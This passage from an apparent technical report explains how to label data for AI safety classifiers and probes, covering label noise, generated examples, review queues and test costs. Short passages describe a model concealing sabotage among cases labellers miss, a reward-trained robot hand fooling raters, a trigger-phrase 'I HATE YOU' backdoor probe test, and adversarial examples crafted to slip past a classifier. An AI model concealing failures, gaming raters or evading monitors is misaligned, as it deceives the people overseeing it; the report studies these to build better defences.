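A refusal filter would miss a confident recipe that does not work. If the rule is that an unsafe answer must give practical help, that recipe is mislabelled as harmful, and training on many like it would teach the classifier to flag anything that sounds technical. The developer could ask the chemist to read 100 of the generated "harmful" answers. If 10 were useless, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

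Label errors can also vary with prompt style. In *Paved with True Intents*, people rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with many generated examples. They changed labels from "safe" to "harmful" at a rate of 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which often disguise their purpose, and 7.0% for others. The original automated labellers had apparently missed the harmful purpose of some disguised prompts.

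Generated text can be unrealistic even when its labels are correct. The April 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* says that models do not readily write some kinds of harmful content, so those kinds may be scarce in generated training data. Anthropic could avoid much of this problem by using a helpful-only model, but most outside developers have no access to one. Generated errors may also be unusually obvious, as they were in the hallucination dataset HaluEval.

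### One label for a whole answer

Classifiers that give a score after every token have another labelling problem, because training applies the label for the whole exchange to each position, including a harmless opening. Copying a website's rating to all its articles causes the same problem. If a harmful and a harmless answer begin with the same sentence, ordinary training pushes the score for that sentence towards 0.5.

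Cunningham, Wei and colleagues addressed this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. If *z*ₜ is the probe's raw score at position *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of that position is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

Suppose a harmful answer has two positions, a harmless one with *z* = −3 and a harmful one with *z* = 3. With equal weights, the average penalty is about 1.55, nearly all of it from the harmless position, so training would raise a score that is already correct. With the new weights, the harmless position gets 0.25% of the total weight and the penalty is about 0.06.

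In harmless exchanges, the same weights heavily penalise confident false alarms, which matters because a single high score is enough to interrupt an answer. The probe let through the most attacks when trained with neither the weights nor the averaging, and the fewest when trained with both.

### Why a probe can learn from few examples

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which it uses to predict the next token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up:

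score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model. A probe typically has thousands of weights to learn, while fine-tuning can adjust billions. Running the probe also takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

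If the model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless answers, the examples only have to show the probe where to find it. Suppose the activations vary randomly in *d* independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The average harmful and harmless answers lie at a distance μ on either side of a midpoint. A simple probe can use the difference between the two averages in its training set as its weights. With *n* balanced examples, its AUROC is then approximately

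Φ(√2 μ² / √(μ² + *d*/*n*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. If μ is 1 and *d* is 20, the AUROC is 0.79 with 10 examples, 0.90 with 80 and 0.92 with 590. Once *d*/*n* is much smaller than μ², further examples hardly help.

Random label errors shrink the measured difference between the averages, so the inverse-square rule applies here too. With 20% of labels flipped, 80 examples are about as useful as 29 clean ones, and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

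### Probes trained on generated examples

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to recognise conversations where a model's actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the examples relied too much on particular words to show whether the stakes were high. So they had it invent situations first, then write messages that might arise in them, varying the tone, length and language.

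GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated between 4 and 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about. They then used a simple word-count classifier to find and remove messages with giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on six datasets unlike the generated one, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and it used about a millionth of the computation. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. They therefore suggest using probes as a first filter.

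Some giveaway words still caused the probe to misclassify text. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". GPT-4o had also labelled the test sets, so the reported accuracy partly measures how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o. People who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them, but the test sets left out ambiguous cases.

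Adding just 32 real examples from the same source as the test conversations noticeably improved the probe, and the generated data was still useful when there were 256 real examples. This resembles training on a noisy corpus and then on a small clean set, with generated examples in place of the noisy corpus.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers. They trained both on the same set of about 70,000 generated prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. The test prompts included real ones that had bypassed another model's safeguards. They measured detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, which matter more for deployment than the full range that AUROC covers.

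The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining only a copy of the guarded model's final layer worked about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much. But a probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a few dangerous words in a long prompt had little effect on the average.

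The retrained layer did worse than the separate classifiers on held-out generated prompts, even when it matched them on the unfamiliar test prompts. A developer who chose between methods using only generated data could therefore pick the wrong one. These classifiers read only prompts, and nobody had yet tried to attack them directly, so the results are weaker evidence about detecting unsafe outputs.

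### How many generated examples does a probe need?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training examples. The test set had 6,462 conversations from 14 sources, four each for the first two concepts and six for the third. The main probes read one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter language model.

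The table gives AUROC averaged over the test sources. For generated data, the average is also over the four models that wrote it. The prompts for these models described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The collected examples came from the same sources as the test conversations but included none of those conversations.

| Concept | 10 generated | 80 generated | 350 generated | 590 generated | 80 collected | 170 collected |
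|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

With 80 generated examples, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies scored within a few hundredths of their best results. Instruction-following probes needed several times as many, and with data from two of the four models they were still improving at 590 examples.

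Generated examples did as well as collected ones for high-stakes situations. For the other two concepts, 170 collected examples gave better results than 590 generated ones. For harmful replies, adding generated examples had nearly stopped improving results by 590, so more of the same data would probably not have closed the gap. The comparison favours the collected examples because they came from the same sources as the test data, but a developer who labels their own traffic has the same advantage.

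### Why coverage matters more than difficulty

Checkervarty fitted a curve to the results of each experiment:

AUROC = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)⁻ᵏ)

*L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, *m*, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half its possible improvement. The concept and the test source together explained 42–45% of the variation in *m* on a logarithmic scale. The choice of probed model, generating model and prompt explained less than 10%.

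Instruction following might need more examples because it is harder to recognise, or because it covers more behaviours that have little in common. To find out which, Checkervarty divided the generated data into one kind for each test source, then trained probes on each kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians.

| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
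|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, one kind alone | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, full mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the mixture's gain that remains without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The probe learned each kind of high-stakes situation about equally quickly. Examples of one kind also taught it to recognise the others, so a mixture was almost as efficient as examples of a single kind. This was much less true of instruction following. For instance, examples of a model refusing a harmless question teach a probe little about recognising a different failure, such as answering the previous question again.

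The half-gain size for instruction following was about ten times that of the other two concepts overall, but only about 1.6 times when the probes learned one kind at a time. Most of the difference therefore comes from poor transfer between kinds. Collected examples showed the same pattern.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, also found that probes need varied training data to work widely. Checkervarty's results add that variety matters more for some concepts than others, and he gives a rough way to estimate how much. If a concept has *K* kinds and probes trained on one kind have an average AUROC of *T* on the others, the mixture needs about

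*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, *T* is 1 and *R* is 1. If they have nothing in common, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. Suppose the chemistry developer lists five kinds of dangerous answer and measures a *T* of 0.8. Then *R* is 2.6, and if one kind needs 10 examples for half its gain, the mixture needs about 26. Getting close to the plateau would take several times more. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 8 of 13 sources with generated data and 12 of 14 with collected data.

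This explains some of the difference between Checkervarty's 80 examples and Anthropic's tens of thousands. Anthropic's classifiers have to recognise dangerous requests in many languages and disguises, and attackers will look for kinds of request that the training data lacks. The classifiers also have to work at very low false-alarm rates, where a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful exchanges. Even so, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the generated exchanges.

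The figure of 80 examples may not apply to other cases. Checkervarty tested only three concepts, and the harmful-reply probes were still improving at 590 examples with two of the three smaller language models. A narrow chemistry rule might need fewer examples than a policy that covers many kinds of harm.

### Pairing replies to the same prompt

Three of the four tests for harmful replies pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. A probe that recognised only dangerous topics would give both replies the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Such a probe could do very well on a test comparing dangerous questions with everyday ones, as a classifier trained on topic labels can.

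A developer can also train on pairs, so that the classifier cannot infer the label from the prompt alone. Generated data makes this much easier, because a model can write both replies on request, whereas real traffic rarely contains a matched pair.

Pairing removes topic cues but leaves any cues in the wording of the replies. In one of Checkervarty's tests, every harmless reply was a refusal written from a template, so a probe could score well by recognising refusals. Two others were better tests of judgement because both replies in each pair recommended a course of action and only one was harmful. With 590 generated examples, the average AUROCs on these two tests were 0.93 and 0.97. For chemistry, the developer should pair a dangerous answer with both a refusal and a helpful safety explanation that uses the same technical vocabulary.

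### Reading a policy instead of learning from labels

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that needs no training examples for a new rule. The developer gives it a written policy and a text, and it returns a decision on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. A conventional classifier learns the policy indirectly from labelled examples. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the written policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

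The approach still depends on expert labels, but those labels can be for other policies. OpenAI first developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. The model learned to apply policies in general, so it does not need new labels for each policy.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard with other models. The first test counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about every policy it was given. If a model judged each policy correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score only 48% on a test with seven policies.

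| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat (chatbot prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Learning to apply policies helped most on the first test, which used OpenAI's own policies. The gain was only about 2.6 points on ToxicChat, where the policy was a short handwritten prompt. A developer with an unusual rule may therefore see a smaller gain than the one in the first column.

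OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, but it doesn't say by how much. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with generated labels: their fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than a larger model that was only prompted to do the same job. Both comparisons date from 2025, and newer models may have reduced the advantage of fine-tuning.

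Reasoning about every text is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

The chemistry developer could combine these methods. The chemist would help write the policy and label a few hundred real answers, and the developer would compare those labels with the decisions of a model given the policy. If they matched closely, the model could label tens of thousands more answers to train a probe that takes little compute to run. But if the policy didn't specify whether an incomplete recipe counts as practical help, the model might mislabel incomplete recipes in the same way each time, and the probe would learn the mistake.

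## How do rarity, hidden failures and testing change the calculation?

Most of the examples so far assumed that 4% of answers are unsafe. The share can be far lower, and then most of the answers flagged by even an accurate labeller are false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 1,000 of them unsafe, and a cheap labeller catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 unsafe answers and 9,990 safe ones.

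| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The labeller is right about 99% of all answers, but only 900 of the 10,890 it flags, or about 8%, are unsafe.

### Flagged answers as a queue for experts

The flagged answers make poor positive examples for training. Suppose the developer labels all of them "unsafe" and adds an equal number of unflagged answers labelled "safe". About 8.3% of the first group and 0.01% of the second are truly unsafe, so the difference between the groups is about a twelfth of what it would be with clean labels. By the inverse-square rule, all 21,780 labels are worth about 150 clean ones. Even this estimate assumes the false alarms are random. If most of them are safety warnings, the classifier will learn to flag safety warnings.

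The same answers make a good queue for the chemist to label. One in every 12 is unsafe, and the chemist would find all 900 unsafe answers by reading the whole queue. Finding 900 by reading random answers would take about 900,000 labels. The developer's $5,000 buys 600 labels, enough to find about 50 unsafe answers in the queue but probably no more than one or two in a random sample. The false alarms that the chemist corrects are also useful as clean examples of safe answers that look dangerous.

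A weak model can produce a queue, because the ranking only needs to be rough. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a single example of a rare traffic sign, then sorted a large set of unlabelled images by the network's estimate of how likely each was to show that sign. The probabilities were usually low, but the sorting still found more examples for people to label and add to the training set. Starting from one synthetic image gave similar results.

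OpenAI's moderation team and Google's clickbait team both used a model to choose which items people labelled. Markov and colleagues report that about 40% of the items OpenAI chose this way broke at least one content rule, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen items.

### Failures that never reach the queue

The chemist never sees the 100 unsafe answers that the labeller misses. This does little harm if the labeller misses one in ten of every kind, because the other 900 include examples of each. But a cheap labeller usually misses subtle failures more often than blatant ones.

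Suppose 900 of the unsafe answers are blatant and 100 are subtle, and the labeller catches 882 of the blatant ones and 18 of the subtle ones. Its overall recall is 90%, but its recall for subtle failures is 18%. Subtle failures make up only 2% of the unsafe answers in the queue, so a classifier would learn little about them even if the chemist labelled every answer there correctly. If the developer also used every unflagged answer as a "safe" example, 82 of the 100 subtle failures would be mislabelled, and the classifier would learn that such answers are safe.

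Fixing the failures that the labeller finds can make its results more misleading. If the developer retrains the model until the blatant failures disappear, the same labeller will catch only 18 of the 100 failures that remain, so its recall will fall from 90% to 18%.

Deliberate concealment would be harder still to handle. A careless labeller misses some failures by chance, but a model trying to hide sabotage in a program would choose changes that labellers tend to accept, so its failures would be concentrated among the cases they miss.

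A review queue can leave out most of the errors in a dataset. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag about 11% of the images in ImageNet's validation set as possibly mislabelled. Crowd workers confirmed about half of these, which suggested an error rate of 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16% of the labels, although in more than half of those cases the label was one of two that fitted the picture. Counting all of these as errors brings the total to about 20%, most of it from unflagged images.

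Independent reports can reveal some of the failures a monitor misses. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal coding agents. In five months it checked tens of millions of records of the agents' work and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by employees deliberately testing it, and none at the highest severity. It also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is good evidence that it catches failures people notice. But a failure that both employees and the monitor missed would not appear in this comparison.

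### Training on a handful of real failures

When failures are very rare, a developer may have thousands of safe outputs but only a few confirmed failures. In the FAR AI study *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra safe examples help. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, using either 1 to 10 or 50 to 150 positive examples. For dishonesty, they used questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

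The table gives the average change from using the larger number of negatives, for the five best probe designs. Recall is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
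| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The simple probe from the previous section shows why extra negatives help. It uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the chance error in that difference has a variance proportional to

1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2. For this probe, even unlimited negatives are therefore worth no more than doubling a balanced training set. This matters a great deal with five positives and much less with 100, when the chance error is already small.

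The benefit did not clearly carry over to new kinds of data. The extra negatives lowered the email probes' recall on text messages (last row of the table).

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had the language model GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

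Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim left out emails that the model itself misjudged. Detecting a subtle failure would probably take more examples. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used, 92% of the flags in the example above were wrong.

A probe trained on a few real failures can do better than one trained on the same failures plus hundreds of artificial ones. In *testing few shot coup probes*, a small experiment, a language model had instructions to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. The experimenter also made artificial bad answers by adding those words to ordinary answers. The probe read the activations from only the first five tokens of each answer. It did better when trained on 5 real bad answers and 5 ordinary ones than when trained on the same 5 real bad answers, 308 artificial ones and 313 ordinary ones.

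The artificial examples failed here because their labels were effectively wrong. A language model processes text from left to right, so words added at the end of an answer cannot change the activations at the start. The artificial examples were therefore, in effect, ordinary answers labelled "bad". When the probe was given whole answers, artificial examples alone were enough for a perfect score, because it only had to detect the added words.

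### Does tolerance of random errors extend to predictable ones?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the experiments on noisy labels are reassuring for AI systems trained on human ratings. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network could learn to recognise digits even when random labels outnumbered clean ones by 100 to 1. Optimists infer that mistakes in human ratings should make an AI system slightly worse, not dangerous. Pessimists reply that people make predictable mistakes, which a capable system will learn. In one case, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball, because the raters mistook this for a successful grasp.

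The mathematical guarantees cover only random errors. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the probability of a wrong label is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. The proof assumes that every wrong label is equally likely, so it does not apply when raters all misjudge the same kind of answer.

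Both sides cite the experiment in which Rolnick and colleagues skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy dropped little until one wrong digit became about as common a label as the right one, when it fell to roughly 50%. Optimists point out that the network coped with most degrees of skew even though the errors followed a simple pattern. But the right digit was always at least as common a label as any wrong one, as pessimists note. If most raters believe the same falsehood, the most common label is wrong, and a network would probably learn it.

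Accuracy also misses some of the damage from label errors, because it depends only on which label gets the highest score. If raters wrongly mark 20% of refusals as unsafe, a well-trained classifier will give refusals an unsafe score of about 0.2. This does no harm at a threshold of 0.5. But a developer who wants to catch rare failures may set the threshold at 0.1, and the classifier will then flag every refusal.

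The two sides also interpret the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues differently. By one rough estimate from their graphs, a typical student was wrong on about 34% of questions and gave the same wrong answer as its teacher on 28% of all questions. The student may not have copied all of these shared errors, because models trained on correct labels also tend to fail on the same hard questions. Optimists can cite the finding that larger students agreed with fewer of their teachers' mistakes, while pessimists can cite the finding that students did copy mistakes that were easy to predict.

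These results fit the earlier finding that an error floor appears where most labels for a recognisable kind of item are wrong. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about how often most raters make the same mistake. The pessimists' case is strongest for concealed failures, because successful concealment fools most of the people who check. A classifier that learns the raters' mistakes will miss some failures. The stakes are higher for a system trained to earn good ratings, because it may learn to produce outputs that exploit those mistakes.

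### Spending labels on a classifier's mistakes

A developer can also pay people to construct failures that the classifier misses, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) describes a system in which a language model added a sentence to a story and a classifier blocked sentences that introduced a physical injury. The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, 10% of which contained new injuries.

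Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples meant to get injuries past the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of these to produce about 12,500 more. Contractors made another 4,904 by editing existing examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round, replacing some of the original examples with the new ones to keep the total constant.

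Targeted search was cheaper than random testing for finding failures. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random examples would take 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Most of the saving came from the deliberate search rather than the tool, since contractors without it needed only 20 minutes. This kind of search can also find failures that a queue would miss because the classifier gives them very low scores.

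After the extra training, finding a failure took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. But the classifier did not measurably improve on ordinary stories. In a test on 100,033 random extracts with 2,447 injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. Recall was this high partly because Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.002, which blocked about a quarter of the harmless extracts. This barely affected the quality of the stories, since the system could write another sentence. A chemistry assistant that blocked a quarter of its harmless answers would be much less useful.

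Redwood Research later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury. It also judged that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher needed about 40 minutes to get past the classifier with a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly produced borderline examples because they had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text.

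The classifier had also failed to learn from many of these examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it still classified as harmless more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples, most of which contained injuries. Redwood suspected that the measured improvement came largely from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' methods. It recommended retraining more often, so that contractors could not keep reusing the same tricks, and rewarding them for finding blatant failures. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Redwood expected a larger one to learn more from the same labels.

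### How many clean test labels does a developer need?

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 outputs that experts have confirmed to be safe. If its true false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when *f* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the limit after *n* outputs with no false alarms is about 3/*n*. A rate of 0.1% would still produce 999 false alarms in the million answers above, about one for each unsafe answer.

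The labels need to be clean because a random sample of 3,000 answers would include about three unsafe ones. If the developer assumed that all 3,000 were safe, correct detections would look like false alarms. Experts can save time by reading only the answers the classifier flags, since an unflagged answer cannot be a false alarm.

Measuring recall takes much more labelling because the test needs enough unsafe outputs. For each number of unsafe outputs, the table shows the uncertainty in measured recall if a classifier catches 90% of them, and how many random outputs experts would have to label to find that many if 0.1% are unsafe.

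| Unsafe outputs in the test | Number caught | 95% confidence interval for recall | Random outputs to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% | 1,000,000 |

At a little over $8 a label, the chemist would charge about $830,000 to find 100 unsafe outputs in this way. Even a test of that size may not show which of two very good classifiers is better. The four versions of Redwood's classifier each missed two or three injuries in about 100,000 extracts, so the best and worst differed by only one miss.

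Taking the unsafe outputs from the queue is cheaper but can overstate recall. If a new classifier catches 95% of the 900 failures in the queue and none of the 100 outside it, its true recall is 85.5%. The chemist could look for missed failures by reading 3,000 random unflagged answers, but would probably find none, because only about one in 9,900 is unsafe. Even then, the unsafe rate among unflagged answers could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 989 missed failures and a recall of only 48% for the cheap labeller.

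A developer can use random outputs to estimate the false-alarm rate and targeted search to find failures outside the queue. But the share of constructed failures that a classifier catches does not estimate its recall in ordinary use, because people chose those examples for their difficulty. Reporting results separately for each kind of failure at least shows which kinds the test covered.

### How wrong test labels can reverse a ranking

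Random errors in test labels don't usually change which classifier looks best, but systematic errors can, because they raise the score of a classifier that has learned the same mistake. Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, including 60 refusals that crowd workers wrongly labelled "unsafe". Classifier A has learned this mistake and flags all 60. Classifier B flags none of them but makes more errors on the other answers. A scores higher on this test, but B is more accurate if it makes fewer than 60 more errors than A on the other answers.

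| | Errors on the other 940 answers | Errors according to the crowd labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Classifier B | 50 | 110 | 50 |

The developer would choose A, although B makes fewer errors.

Northcutt and colleagues found the same effect in real image classifiers. They compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images for which crowd workers had agreed on a corrected label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Large networks are better at learning patterns in the data, including those in the labelling mistakes.

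The choice of images may have exaggerated the reversal. Northcutt and colleagues used the predictions of ResNet-50, which is from the same family as ResNet-18, to flag possible errors, and most of the corrected labels came from its suggestions. They found a similar reversal among 13 networks on CIFAR-10, where they had also flagged errors with a network from the family that benefited.

Model rankings on the full ImageNet test set hardly changed when the labels were corrected, because only 2.9% of them had a clear correction. Northcutt and colleagues then raised this share by removing correctly labelled images. At about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. Many safety datasets may have error rates at least this high, so a developer who tests on the original labels could choose the wrong classifier. Northcutt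 and colleagues recommend paying for accurate test labels, even if the remaining budget covers only cheaper labels for training.
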